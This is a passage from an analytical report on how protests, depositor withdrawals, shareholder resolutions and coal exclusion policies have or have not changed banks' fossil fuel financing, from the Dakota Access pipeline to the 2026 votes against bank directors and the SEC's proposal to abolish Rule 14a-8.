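Without the planned construction, the total is $3.8 billion to $4.2 billion, which is still too high. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so including the fall in market value counts some of the losses from the delay twice. The company made its August forecasts while asking a judge not to halt construction, which gave it a reason to overestimate its losses. The $1.4 billion assumes a year-long stoppage and includes $913 million of revenue for all of 2017, but the pipeline missed only five months. The $1.8 billion is based on two months of losses at $900 million a month, a rate the company gave in the same court filing, but that rate can hardly be right if a full year's revenue was $913 million.

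A more cautious estimate adds five months of revenue, about $380 million, to the $450 million that the company said it had lost by mid-November. The total is roughly $830 million, not counting any extra spending on security or lawyers, which is still a large loss on a $3.78 billion project.

Fredericks and colleagues also used an event study to test whether the protests affected the share price. An event study compares a share's return on a given day with the return predicted from its usual relationship to the market. The company did worse than predicted on several tense days, but its largest shortfall against the S&P 500, 7.7%, came on 21 November 2016. Police had turned water cannon on protesters around that date, and on the same day Energy Transfer Partners announced a merger that was expected to cut its investors' quarterly payout by 27%. The study cannot separate the effects of the two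 events, and Fredericks and colleagues don't claim that social pressure explains all of the share price's decline.

The disagreement over the estimate has mostly been about who is to blame for the costs. InsideSources reported that industry analysts and energy groups asked whether the costs would have arisen without environmental activists, while Fredericks and colleagues blame the company for ignoring the tribe's rights. Under both explanations, the camp, the lawsuits and the Corps' hesitation caused the losses. The record contains no evidence that account closures delayed the pipeline.

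The courts remained the bigger threat to the pipeline after the oil began to flow. In July 2020 a federal judge ordered it shut down, and its parent company, Energy Transfer, lost close to $2.5 billion in market value that day, according to First Peoples Worldwide (2020). An appeals court let the pipeline keep running. In January 2021 that court agreed with the tribe that the Corps should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before allowing the crossing, but it let the oil keep flowing while the Corps wrote one.

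### Whether depositors left

The $4.4 billion in withdrawals listed on the Defund DAPL website cost the banks far less than that, because a deposit is money a bank already owes its customer. When the customer withdraws it, the bank loses only the profit it would have made by lending it, perhaps a few cents a year on each dollar. The personal withdrawals were also tiny compared with the roughly $1.1 trillion in deposits at the lenders' American branches that Homanen studied.

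Homanen looked for withdrawals that nobody had reported to campaigners, using official data on more than 100,000 branches from 2012 to 2017. Nine of the seventeen lenders had sizeable branch networks in the United States. Homanen used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in their deposit growth in the year to June 2017 with the change at other banks. Growth at the lenders' branches was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, a large drop for branches whose deposits grew by an average of 8.3% a year.

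Across 10,902 branches averaging $101 million each, this comes to between $16.5 billion and $22 billion. But a dollar that moves from Citigroup to a local savings bank lowers growth at one and raises it at the other, so the comparison counts it twice. If all the money moved this way, the true loss was half as large, between $8.25 billion and $11 billion.

Even $8.25 billion is almost a hundred times the personal withdrawals reported on the campaigners' website. Most people who change banks don't report it to a website, but the gap is wide enough that other events that year may also have contributed. One was the scandal at Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, though Homanen still finds a significant drop with Wells Fargo left out. The tests also treat thousands of branches as separate pieces of evidence, although there were only nine banks.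 If one bank had cut its savings rates nationwide, all its branches would have lost deposits together.

The study's best evidence comes from comparisons between branches of the same bank, which avoid that problem. Deposits at the lenders' branches grew more slowly in states where more people had searched Google for "Donate to Standing Rock", and in counties where at least 70% of people believed that global warming was happening. Large uninsured deposits, whose owners had the most to lose if a bank failed, did not clearly change. Protest is therefore a more likely motive than worry about the banks' safety, though people who disliked the pipeline may also have been quicker to leave over fake accounts.

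Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier (2024), in *Some Don't Like it Hot*, scored each large French banking brand from 2010 to 2020 by how often and how harshly campaigners had attacked it over fossil fuels. An attack's weight in the score halved every six months. They then compared household deposits at different banks in the same *département* (a French county) in the same month. They assumed that customers would not connect a local bank with its parent unless its name showed the link. Customers of Crédit du Nord, for example, might not have known that it belonged to Société Générale.

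A bank whose score was one standard deviation worse held 3.5% less in household current accounts, or about €9 million less per bank in each *département*. It also had almost 6% less in outstanding home loans. Its interest rate on new home loans was about 0.02 percentage points lower, which would save a borrower about €40 a year on a €200,000 mortgage. Neither praise from campaigners nor attacks over other social or environmental issues had a significant effect.

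Most of the effect on deposits appeared after February 2017, when a new law made the receiving bank handle the paperwork of moving a current account. Before that, only customers in richer, better educated or greener areas seem to have reacted. Many people may have disapproved of their bank but found leaving too much trouble. Other explanations are possible, because easier switching would have hurt any bank with unhappy customers, and the two most criticised brands were closing many branches. The estimated effect grows when Mazet-Sonilhac and Mésonnier control for the number of branches.

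Similarly, Ongena and Dursun-de Neef (2024), in *Climate Change and Bank Deposits*, found that after unusually warm weather, Americans moved money out of banks that finance fossil fuels. Some depositors probably do punish banks for what they finance, though only modestly.

It is unclear whether losing deposits changes a bank's lending to fossil fuel companies. Mazet-Sonilhac argues in *Banks Under Pressure* that pressure from depositors could make up for banks' departures from climate alliances. But the French study measured deposits and home loans, and Homanen left the effect on banks' later behaviour to future research. A bank that loses 3.5% of its current accounts in a county can attract new savers or borrow from investors, at some extra cost, and keep its oil clients.

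### The banks' rules on Indigenous peoples

Thirteen of the seventeen lenders had signed the Equator Principles, which at the time called for the "free, prior and informed consent" of Indigenous peoples whom a project would harm. Fredericks and colleagues say the loan directly contradicted that promise. But the Principles called for less scrutiny of projects in rich countries, on the assumption that national law already protected people and the environment. The Corps had approved the pipeline, so a bank could lend without asking whether the tribe had agreed.

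In 2017 ten of the signatory banks asked the association that runs the Principles to drop this assumption. That November the association announced a revision that would focus particularly on climate change and human rights, including those of Indigenous peoples. This is the campaign's clearest effect on the banks' own rules, and it came from lenders the dispute had embarrassed. But even under a strict consent rule, a bank could still give a pipeline company general credit, which the Principles don't cover.

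Individual banks' promises were less reliable. Homanen notes that U.S. Bank, which was not one of the seventeen, said it would stop financing pipeline projects but later withdrew the promise. The Nordic bank Nordea excluded three companies behind the pipeline, partly because the companies would not discuss the dispute. Shareholders have since brought proposals on Indigenous rights to a vote at the annual meetings of Citigroup and other banks.

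## Climate resolutions at the annual meetings of British, Japanese and American banks

Shareholders can ask a bank's other owners to vote on its fossil fuel financing at the annual meeting, whereas customers who close their accounts lose any further say over the bank. Britain, Japan and the United States have different rules on who may propose such a vote and what happens if the proposal passes.

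### Who may file and what a vote can do

| Country | Who may file | Votes needed | Effect if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Holders of 5% of the votes, or 100 shareholders with an average of £100 of paid-up share capital each | 75% for a special resolution | Binds the board |
| Japan | Holders of 1% of the votes, or of 300 votes, for at least six months | Two thirds to change the company's articles | Binds the company |
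| United States | Holders of $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three | Usually a majority | Usually advisory |

British boards have reason to worry about resolutions that win far less than 75% of the vote. According to ShareAction, a British charity that organises investors, the country's corporate governance code says that when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation, the company should say how it will consult shareholders and later report what it changed as a result.

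Shareholders of a Japanese company with a board can vote only on matters that the law or the company's articles of incorporation (its basic rules) reserve for them, so campaigners who want a climate plan have to propose an article calling for one. That gives cautious investors a reason to vote against such a proposal. Kiko Network (2020), a Japanese climate group, found that some of the opposition to its first bank resolution arose because it was worded as a change to the articles, although Japanese shareholders commonly file resolutions in this form.

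American shareholder proposals are mostly advisory because state law gives the board the authority to run the business. A board can ignore even a majority vote, though doing so may displease the shareholders who elect it.

### Barclays and HSBC

In January 2020, ShareAction and a group of investors filed a resolution directing Barclays to phase out financing for energy companies not aligned with the 2015 Paris Agreement. In March, as more investors pledged to support it, the board proposed its own net-zero resolution, according to BloombergQuint's *Barclays shareholders vote to support U.K. bank's climate plan*. ShareAction recommended voting for both. In its notice of the meeting, Barclays (2020) told shareholders that the board opposed ShareAction's resolution mainly because, as a special resolution, it would bind the bank.

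At Barclays' 2020 annual meeting, the board's climate resolution passed with 99.93% of the vote and ShareAction's failed with 23.95%, according to the bank's *Results of Annual General Meeting*. Investors withheld another 1.56 billion votes, which British law does not count. BankTrack's *24% of shareholders voice dissent at Barclays’ current fossil fuel support* reported that, with those included, almost 34% of the votes did not follow the board's advice. Both percentages exceeded the 20% threshold above which Barclays had to consult shareholders.

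A year later Market Forces, which campaigns on fossil fuel finance, asked Barclays for "further and improved" targets to phase out its fossil fuel services. Support fell to 14.04%, according to *Market Forces climate change resolution*, a record kept by the UN-backed investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. Adam McGibbon of Market Forces complained in Portfolio Adviser's *Mixed reaction as just 14% vote in favour of Barclays’ climate resolution* that Barclays had provided another $27 billion to fossil fuels in 2020. When the bank put its own climate strategy to a vote in 2022, opposition was less than a percentage point below the 20% that would have obliged it to consult again.

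ShareAction got further at HSBC without a vote on its own resolution. It filed the resolution in early 2021 with 117 individuals and 15 institutions managing $2.4 trillion, according to ShareAction's *HSBC sends shockwaves as it commits to end coal financing* (2021). On 11 March HSBC (2021) announced a special resolution of its own, and the investors withdrew theirs. The bank's resolution committed it to set targets for aligning its financing with the Paris Agreement, and to stop financing coal power and thermal coal mining by 2030 in the European Union and other rich countries and by 2040 elsewhere. It passed with 99.71% of the vote, HSBC reported.

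The HSBC investors thus won a binding commitment with dates for coal, while a 24% vote at Barclays won a consultation on top of the board's own plan. But the Barclays vote probably made the HSBC deal easier to get, because HSBC's board negotiated ten months later, knowing that a quarter of a big bank's voting shareholders might vote against the board. A deal also has disadvantages for campaigners, because the board writes the final text and investors never reveal how many of them would have backed something tougher.

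### Mizuho and MUFG

Kiko Network says its 2020 resolution at Mizuho was the first climate resolution in Japan. It would have required the bank to disclose its climate risks and publish a plan to align its investments with the Paris Agreement. The resolution won 34.5% of the votes cast before the meeting, about half of what it needed, according to The Japan Times' *Mizuho investors reject shareholder climate resolution* (2020). BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, voted against it. Mizuho called the proposal "inappropriate" and said it already disclosed such goals. In April, between the filing and the vote, the bank had announced it would stop financing new coal-fired power stations.

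A similar resolution at MUFG's meeting on 29 June 2021 won 22.71% of the vote, according to PRI's *Aligning Business Strategy to the Paris Agreement*. The bank had published a carbon neutrality declaration on 17 May, and the sponsors claimed in Kiko Network's *Shareholders send MUFG a stark climate warning* (2021) that their resolution had prompted it. The board then used the declaration to argue against the resolution, telling shareholders that its strategy already contained the "essential content" of the proposal, according to the news report *MUFG board beats back climate resolution as activists falter in Japan*.

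Management at all four banks made a concession after campaigners filed their resolutions and before shareholders voted. Such concessions give moderate investors a reason to side with the board. The drop in support from 34.5% at Mizuho to 22.71% at MUFG therefore doesn't show that the MUFG campaign was weaker, and the percentage alone is a poor measure of what a resolution achieved.

### JPMorgan in 2020

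Support was highest at JPMorgan in May 2020, when 49.6% backed a proposal on aligning the bank's lending with the Paris Agreement. Rainforest Action Network's *JPMorgan Chase Faces Unprecedented Vote Against Its Financing of Fossil Fuels* (2020) described this as a vote to "require" a plan, but the proposal only requested a report, and the bank could have ignored it even if a majority had voted for it. JPMorgan counts abstentions as votes against, as the shareholder advocacy group Majority Action (2020) pointed out. If abstentions made up more than 0.8% of the total, supporters outnumbered opponents.

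Some shareholders also blamed Lee Raymond, JPMorgan's lead independent director and a former chief executive of Exxon. Votes against him more than doubled from the year before, to 15.3%, even though the bank had already said he would give up the lead role by the end of the summer, according to Majority Action (2020). JPMorgan responded to its near-defeat in an advisory vote by promising, in October 2020, to align its financing for oil and gas, electricity and carmaking with the Paris Agreement, using targets that it could later change.

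### Why support fell

From 2022, campaigners filed resolutions asking large American banks to stop financing new fossil fuel supply, but won only around a tenth of the votes. This was a much tougher request than asking JPMorgan for a report, because the banks would have had to turn away some of their biggest clients.

Shareholders of Sumitomo Mitsui (SMFG), another of Japan's three "megabanks", voted on two climate proposals at its annual meeting that June. A general request like the one at MUFG won more than MUFG's 23%, although fuel prices were soaring after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A new, more specific proposal won less support. A campaigner told EnviroNews Nigeria that its share of the vote was about the same as for similar proposals at American and European banks that year.

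In 2024, 22.58% of votes at Japan's Mizuho supported a proposal that the bank assess whether its clients had credible plans to cut emissions, according to PRI's *Partial amendment to the Articles of Incorporation*. A proposal on the same subject won 10% the following year, according to PRI's *Disclosure of assessment of clients’ climate change transition plans*. Tougher wording cannot explain the drop. Campaigners called the two requests identical in Kiko Network's *Japan AGM megabanks and trading houses’ votes reveal big investors fail* (2025) and blamed the investors.

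Large asset managers had changed how they voted. BlackRock, by its own count, backed 47% of environmental and social proposals worldwide in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. It said that many proposals had become too prescriptive or lacked economic merit. The managers were also under pressure from American states that had turned against ESG investing. If a few managers like BlackRock hold a fifth of a bank's votes, support for a resolution can fall by 20 percentage points when they stop backing it.

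At JPMorgan, support fell much further for proposals on political questions than for an ordinary governance proposal. American Banker's *JPMorgan shareholders reject call for more lobbying disclosures* (2026) reports that a proposal for a report on whether the bank's political spending matched its public positions won 31.6% of the vote in 2023, while a similar proposal about lobbying won 13.2% in 2026. Support for separating the jobs of chair and chief executive fell only from about 42% in 2020 to 35.1% in 2026, so shareholders had not become much more loyal to management in general.

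Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, made social and political proposals easier to bring to a vote, which probably let through more of the prescriptive kind that investors reject. Under President Trump it made them easier to exclude. In February 2025 SEC staff advised that a large investor could lose the simpler reporting rules for passive shareholders if it made its vote for directors depend on a policy change. That gave big managers another reason for caution, but support at the American banks had fallen three years earlier, so the SEC's 2025 changes can't have started the decline.

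### Votes against directors in 2026

Some campaigners responded by targeting directors, whose elections are binding and, at most large banks, annual. ShareAction (2026) asked shareholders to vote against Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chair and chief executive, because the bank had replaced its bans on directly financing coal and Arctic oil and gas projects with case-by-case assessment in October 2025. It argued that investors could no longer tell which projects the bank would refuse, and that Dimon was responsible for the board's oversight of that risk. ShareAction made the same case against David Solomon at Goldman Sachs, which had weakened its policies in December 2025, but acknowledged that Goldman had almost halved its thermal coal financing between 2022 and 2024.

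In Japan, Market Forces replaced its usual disclosure proposals with a campaign for votes against megabank directors. Its *Climate Financial Group Urges Shareholders to Vote Against Directors at Japan’s Megabanks* (2026) called such votes "more direct and effective" and said that years of dialogue and proposals had left the fundamental risks unresolved.

| Director | Bank and role | Votes against in 2026 |
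|---|---|---|
| Jamie Dimon | JPMorgan, chair and chief executive | 5.2% |
| David Solomon | Goldman Sachs, chair and chief executive | 5.0% |
| Makoto Takashima | SMFG, chair | 21.5% |
| Junichi Hanzawa | MUFG, chief executive | 10.8% |
| Hironori Kamezawa | MUFG, chair | 4.5% |
| Takashi Tsukioka | Mizuho, chair | 5% |

The American percentages are calculated from the vote counts in JPMorgan Chase's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and Goldman Sachs' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), excluding abstentions. Neither campaign had much effect. Dimon received fewer votes against him than his fellow director Stephen Burke did. At Goldman, 29% voted against executive pay and 26% against another director, Kimberley Harris, so its shareholders were willing to oppose the board on other matters.

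Market Forces (2026) presented the SMFG vote as one of the largest ever against a Japanese bank director and a sign of dissatisfaction with the bank's governance and climate risk. The voting figures don't show why investors voted as they did. MUFG provides more fossil fuel financing than SMFG, yet under 5% of votes went against its chair, so climate probably doesn't explain most of the vote against Takashima.

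Climate proposals at the same two American banks received very different levels of support. Goldman Sachs' *2026 shareholder highlights* (2026) reports that 18% supported a request for the bank to publish the ratio of its clean energy to fossil fuel financing. A proposal at JPMorgan won 1.18%, but it asked how the bank's $1.5 trillion programme for critical American industries fitted with its climate commitments. The JPMorgan vote is therefore weak evidence of how many shareholders would support less fossil fuel financing.

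### Whether owners who stay can change a bank

The HSBC deal, which ShareAction called "a massive win for shareholder power", is the best evidence for keeping bank shares rather than selling them in protest, because investors who had sold would have had no resolution to withdraw as part of the deal. JPMorgan's decision to publish its energy financing ratio after talks with New York City's comptroller supports the same view. Goldman's board opposed the same request, which won only a minority of votes and failed, so negotiation again achieved more than a vote.

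The Japanese campaigners claim results beyond disclosure, saying that five years of their engagement led banks and trading houses to withdraw from fossil fuel projects in Asia. Their example is Mitsui & Co., which left a gas-fired power project in Bangladesh in 2023. But Mitsui is a trading house, not a bank, and the campaigners' statement doesn't show that it would have stayed without their engagement.

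McGibbon's complaint about Barclays represents the opposing view, that banks answer votes with plans and reports but keep financing fossil fuels. The campaigners' own ranking gives this view some support. Barclays' annual fossil fuel financing rose by more than half between 2021 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation, while MUFG's and JPMorgan's hardly changed. Because most of that money went to oil and gas, and the firmest promises concerned coal, these totals can't show whether commitments like HSBC's worked. They suggest, however, that high votes in 2020 and 2021 did not lead to large cuts in overall financing.

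The promises have also proved easy to reverse in the United States. No binding resolution required JPMorgan's coal and Arctic restrictions, and after management dropped them, shareholders could do little except vote against the directors.

### The SEC's plan to abolish its proposal rule

American shareholders may soon lose Rule 14a-8, which gets their proposals onto the ballot. It requires companies to include qualifying proposals in the proxy materials they send to all shareholders before a meeting. A company that wanted to leave one out used to ask SEC staff for a letter saying they would not recommend action against the company. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests for the coming season, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC’s Atkins says no-action policy shift yields few proxy season disruptions*. They would still send a "no objection" letter if a company declared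 that it had good grounds, but they would not check those grounds, according to Mondaq's *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*. By August 2026 they had stopped sending those letters too, according to Skadden's *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2026).

Even after the change, Goldman put every shareholder proposal that arrived on time to a vote in 2026 "in light of uncertainty" at the SEC, though it thought it could have excluded some (Bloomberg Law, *Goldman Sachs Sends All Timely Shareholder Proposals to Votes*, 2026).

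On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had complained that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals that reached a vote in the 2025–2026 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Atkins called this a "tyranny of the minority". Without the rule, state law and company bylaws would determine whether companies must publish shareholders' proposals, and no state currently requires it, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

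The SEC expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits, and cites a study in which companies' shares gained an extra 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. This criticism of the SEC's accounting is fair, but it has little bearing on climate proposals at banks, which have almost always failed.

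Public comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season. Experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could put the change on hold. Shareholders would still elect directors, but the SEC also wants to end notices of exempt solicitation, which investors file on its public database to argue for or against a ballot item. Campaigners against a bank's directors would then need another way to reach other shareholders.

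## Coal exclusion policies since 2015: what they ban, what they allow, and which were withdrawn

When shareholders pressed HSBC and Mizuho in 2020 and 2021, the banks' firmest promises were about coal. Other banks had been making similar promises since 2015, when governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference.

Bank of America, a long-standing target of Rainforest Action Network, told its annual meeting in May 2015 that it would keep reducing its lending to coal mining companies. Crédit Agricole said the same month that it would stop financing coal mines. By the time the Paris climate conference opened on 30 November, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Natixis had also adopted coal restrictions. Several American coal producers went bankrupt that year, so the banks were partly giving up business that had become risky. By early 2017 the big French banks had also stopped financing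 new coal power plants worldwide.

In June 2015 Norway's parliament told the country's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest shareholders, to drop mining and power companies that depended on thermal coal for at least 30% of their business. Very large coal producers could stay below 30% if they also sold enough copper or iron ore. In 2019 parliament added size limits of 20 million tonnes of thermal coal a year or 10 gigawatts of coal power capacity. The following year the fund excluded the miners Glencore and Anglo American and the German power company RWE.

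In December 2019, Goldman Sachs ruled out direct financing of new thermal coal mines and most new coal plants. JPMorgan adopted a similar ban in February 2020 and also turned away companies that earned most of their revenue from coal mining. The other large American banks had comparable rules by the end of 2021.

### The spread to Asia

Japan's three megabanks said in 2019 and 2020 that they would stop financing new coal plants, at first with exceptions. KB Financial led the South Korean banks in September 2020 by ending project finance for coal power. In September 2021, President Xi Jinping told the United Nations that China would build no new coal power projects abroad. Bank of China stopped financing new overseas coal mines and plants a few weeks later.

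Xi's pledge did not apply to coal plants inside China. According to Urgewald's *A growing rift in the finance industry* (2026), Chinese commercial banks provided 62% of the world's bank financing for coal between 2022 and 2025, and 99% of their coal financing went to domestic companies. Only one Chinese financial institution restricts coal financing in China. The pledge mattered more for China's state policy banks, which had financed many of the overseas plants. Urgewald's figures do not include these banks.

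Coal policies are patchy elsewhere in Asia. Urgewald counts 15 Taiwanese banks with coal restrictions and firm exit dates, four of Malaysia's largest banks with coal policies, and five Thai banks that have ruled out new coal or set targets to reduce their exposure. Only two of India's top 30 banks, Federal Bank and RBL Bank, have an explicit exclusion or exit policy, and only two banks in Indonesia have restrictions. Worldwide, more than 400 banks, insurers and investors restrict coal in some way, according to Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026).

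### The clauses

Two policies that "exclude coal" can affect very different sets of companies. ShareAction set out the rules of four American banks clause by clause in two investor briefings, *JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2026) and *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026).

| Clause | JPMorgan, until October 2025 | Goldman Sachs, until December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project finance for new thermal coal mines | None | "Generally" none | None | None, with exceptions |
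| Project finance for new coal plants | None without carbon capture | "Generally" none without carbon capture | None without carbon capture | None |
| Limit on a miner's revenue from coal | 50% | No limit | 20%, unless the miner is diversifying | 25%, for bond underwriting and merger advice |
| Miners planning new coal mines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Power companies planning new coal plants | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No new clients |
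| Exit date for coal power | None | None | None | 2030 in OECD countries, 2040 elsewhere |
| Full coverage of lending and bond underwriting | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The project ban is the most common clause and the one that restricts a bank's business least, because project finance is a small part of fossil fuel financing. Even so, it can have gaps. JPMorgan's ban covered the purchase, expansion and refinancing of existing mines, while Goldman's covered only new ones. Three of the four banks made an exception for plants with carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it leaves the chimney. In Singapore, the policies of DBS, OCBC and UOB do not rule out financing coal plants that serve industry, according to Market Forces' *Singaporean banks policy analysis*.

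A ban on project finance may do little to restrict coal financing, because it doesn't stop a power company from taking out general corporate loans. South Korean banks' coal financing, for example, more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, to $1.75 billion, and Urgewald attributes most of the growth to the needs of the national power company, KEPCO.

A threshold deals with that problem by excluding companies that rely too heavily on coal, instead of individual projects. Banks usually measure coal's share of revenue for miners, and its share of electricity generation or capacity for power companies. Thresholds often come with exceptions. Morgan Stanley will still serve a miner above its 20% threshold if the company has a public strategy to diversify or the deal helps it diversify. There is a reasonable case for such exceptions, since a power company replacing coal plants with wind farms needs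 to borrow, and a strict threshold could cut it off halfway. But they work only if the bank judges the company's strategy well.

McCully and Meister proposed a standard for that judgement in *How to Exit Coal* (2021), a briefing for financial institutions. The briefing calls on companies to cancel all expansion and publish a closing date for every coal facility. Facilities in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have to close by 2030, and all others by 2040. Urgewald reports that 95% of coal companies have no phase-out plan, so a bank that insisted on one would have to drop almost the whole industry.

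None of the four American banks excluded mining companies for opening new coal mines. Citigroup's rule on new coal plants applies only to new clients, so a power company that already banks there can build one and remain a client. A clause excluding companies that expand their coal operations would apply even to those whose share of revenue from coal is below a bank's threshold. In September 2026, the government of New South Wales approved the expansion of two open-cut mines owned by Yancoal and Glencore, which could now operate until 2045, according to Urgewald. Coal's share of Glencore's revenue is low because the company earns most of its money from metals and commodity trading.

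A bank that has set a date for exiting coal may be free to keep lending to coal companies until then. Citigroup already refuses to underwrite bonds for miners above its 25% threshold, but has given itself until 2030 to end its credit exposure to them. Many other policies restrict lending first, and bond underwriting later or not at all. For a large coal company that can sell bonds instead of borrowing from banks, whether and when a policy restricts underwriting can matter more than the threshold.

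Most policies also exempt metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use in blast furnaces, although some of those adopted in 2023 limited support for it too, according to Reclaim Finance's *Analysing the quality of coal policies*. The exemption is usually defended on the grounds that steelmakers have fewer substitutes for coal than power companies do. Urgewald and its partners have identified 160 companies with 252 metallurgical coal expansion projects, which would raise world production by half, according to Creamer Media's *New metallurgical coal list highlights decarbonisation need beyond thermal coal exiting* (2025). French and Italian banks with long-standing thermal coal policies still finance some of these companies. Manickawasagar (2026), in *Charbon : les banques européennes financent une bombe climatique en Australie*, counts 19 European banks, including BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole,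 that have financed companies developing coal projects in Australia's Bowen Basin. The 19 also include the Italian banks UniCredit and Intesa Sanpaolo, according to Neri (2026) in *Il carbone sfigura l’Australia, le banche europee finanziano chi lo estrae*.

### The Global Coal Exit List

To apply a threshold, a bank needs to know how much coal each client mines or burns. Many companies don't publish that figure, and conglomerates can hide it in a division called "energy" or "resources". Urgewald has compiled the data since 2017 in its Global Coal Exit List, which anyone can download. The list covers more than 1,500 parent companies and 1,150 subsidiaries in the thermal coal business. Urgewald's *Still Banking on Coal* (2026) explains that these include miners, power companies, traders, transport companies and manufacturers of equipment for new coal plants.

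Urgewald's list includes companies based on coal's share of their business, the absolute size of their coal business, or their plans to expand it. In the first edition, the limits were 30% of revenue or power generation, 20 million tonnes of coal a year, or 10 gigawatts of coal plants. Norway chose the same tonnage and gigawatt limits in 2019. Urgewald has since made its own limits stricter.

Each institution that uses the list decides for itself whether to exclude a company, which columns of the data to use and where to set its limits. Urgewald counts 717 financial institutions that use the list to monitor or restrict coal financing. That is well above the number with coal restrictions, so some evidently use it only for monitoring. A bank that excluded only the companies developing new mines, plants or other coal facilities would exclude over 40% of those on the list.

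### How campaigners score the policies

Reclaim Finance grades policies in its Coal Policy Tracker, which covered 505 banks, insurers and investors in February 2024. Five of the tracker's seven criteria concern thermal coal: projects, companies that are expanding, coal's share of a company's business, the largest producers and plant operators, and the institution's own exit strategy. The other two cover metallurgical coal projects and the companies planning them. In its Oil & Gas Policy Tracker, Reclaim Finance scores the main criteria from 0 to 10 and deducts one or two points for exceptions and other loopholes.

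ShareAction uses a simpler system, in which a bank meets a criterion fully, meets it with technical or "material" exceptions, or fails it. ShareAction gave Goldman's old ban on financing coal mines a pass with material exceptions, because the ban covered only new mines and the word "generally" allowed undefined exceptions.

Both systems grade the wording of a bank's policy, which may differ considerably from its lending. A bank with no coal clients can score highly by promising not to finance any, while a bank with a poor score may be leaving the sector for commercial reasons. Many Thai banks without coal policies seem to be doing this, and Urgewald found that they too had cut their coal financing significantly.

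### A worked example

Suppose a diversified miner has annual revenue of $50 billion, including $10 billion (20%) from thermal coal, and a company that mines only thermal coal has annual revenue of $2 billion. If both sell their coal at $100 a tonne, the diversified miner produces 100 million tonnes a year and the coal company 20 million. The diversified miner also plans to open a new coal mine.

A bank with a weak policy refuses project finance for new coal mines and refuses to lend to companies that earn more than half their revenue from thermal coal. A bank with a strong policy refuses all services to any company that earns more than 10% of its revenue from thermal coal, mines more than 10 million tonnes a year, or plans a new coal mine.

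| Request | Bank with the weak policy | Bank with the strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified miner wants project finance for its new mine | Refuses | Refuses |
| Diversified miner wants a general corporate loan | Lends | Refuses |
| Diversified miner wants to sell a bond | Underwrites it | Refuses |
| Coal company wants a general corporate loan | Refuses | Refuses |
| Coal company wants to sell a bond | Underwrites it | Refuses |

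The weak policy cuts off loans to the company that mines 20 million tonnes of coal, but the diversified miner, which mines 100 million, can still get a corporate loan and spend it on the new mine. Morgan Stanley's threshold (above 20%) and Citigroup's (25% or more) would not exclude the diversified miner either. The original 30% rule of Norway's fund would not exclude it, but the fund's later limit of 20 million tonnes would.

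The share of revenue from coal can also change without any change in mining. If the price of coal halved and other prices stayed the same, the diversified miner's coal revenue would fall to $5 billion out of $45 billion, or 11%. A bank with a 15% threshold could then take the company back as a client, even though the company would be mining as much coal as before.

The weak policy excludes even fewer companies because it doesn't count metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel. If the pure coal company earned 60% of its revenue from metallurgical coal, its thermal share would be 40%, and the weak policy would no longer exclude it. The strong policy would still exclude the company unless it stopped mining thermal coal and mined only for steelmakers. JPMorgan's old threshold avoided this gap because it counted revenue from "coal" of any kind.

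### The withdrawals

Bank of America was the first large American bank to withdraw its coal exclusions. By 2021 it had ruled out direct financing of new thermal coal mines and coal plants. In December 2023, while several Republican-led states were attacking such policies, it replaced the bans with an extra review of each deal by senior staff.

JPMorgan's old policy stated that the bank "will not provide project financing" for coal mines or "financial services to clients deriving the majority of their revenues" from coal extraction. ShareAction's side-by-side comparison shows that in October 2025 the bank moved both items to a list of "restricted activities", which it now considers case by case "in line with its risk appetite and commercial interests". It did the same with coal plants. The bank hardly changed how it defines coal business, but it no longer promises to refuse any of it.

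Goldman made almost the same change in December 2025. Its policy had listed financing for new thermal coal mines among the activities it would "generally forgo", but now calls for "enhanced due diligence and review". On paper Goldman gave up less than JPMorgan, because it had never set a revenue threshold and already decided case by case, according to ShareAction. But a banker who wants to finance a new coal mine now only has to get through a review instead of arguing for an exception.

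The two Spanish banks loosened their policies without abandoning them. Banking on Climate Chaos reports that CaixaBank relaxed its position on metallurgical coal, while Santander rewrote its policy so it can finance more companies that earn over 25% of their revenue from coal power. HSBC kept its commitments but added a foreword to its transition plan allowing exceptions "within the intention of the policy". Depending on who interprets that intention, these exceptions could weaken the coal exit dates its shareholders approved in 2021.

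The number of coal policies among the 65 largest banks fell from 46 to 44 in the year to May 2026, according to Banking on Climate Chaos. The drop probably reflects JPMorgan and Goldman, the two banks that replaced their exclusions with reviews that year. The count does not capture the changes at Santander and CaixaBank because both still have policies. Bank of America had dropped its bans too early to contribute to the decline.

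Most banks have kept their coal rules. Niko Lusiani of RAN told Urgewald that the "vast majority" of those that left the NZBA had done so. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup still have the thresholds described above. In France, Crédit Mutuel has kept the strict fossil fuel policy it adopted in 2021, and La Banque Postale has similar rules. Banks now rarely tighten their rules. Nordea extended its restrictions to new liquefied natural gas terminals in 2026, but it had also dropped limits on lending to companies that depend on Arctic or shale oil and gas.

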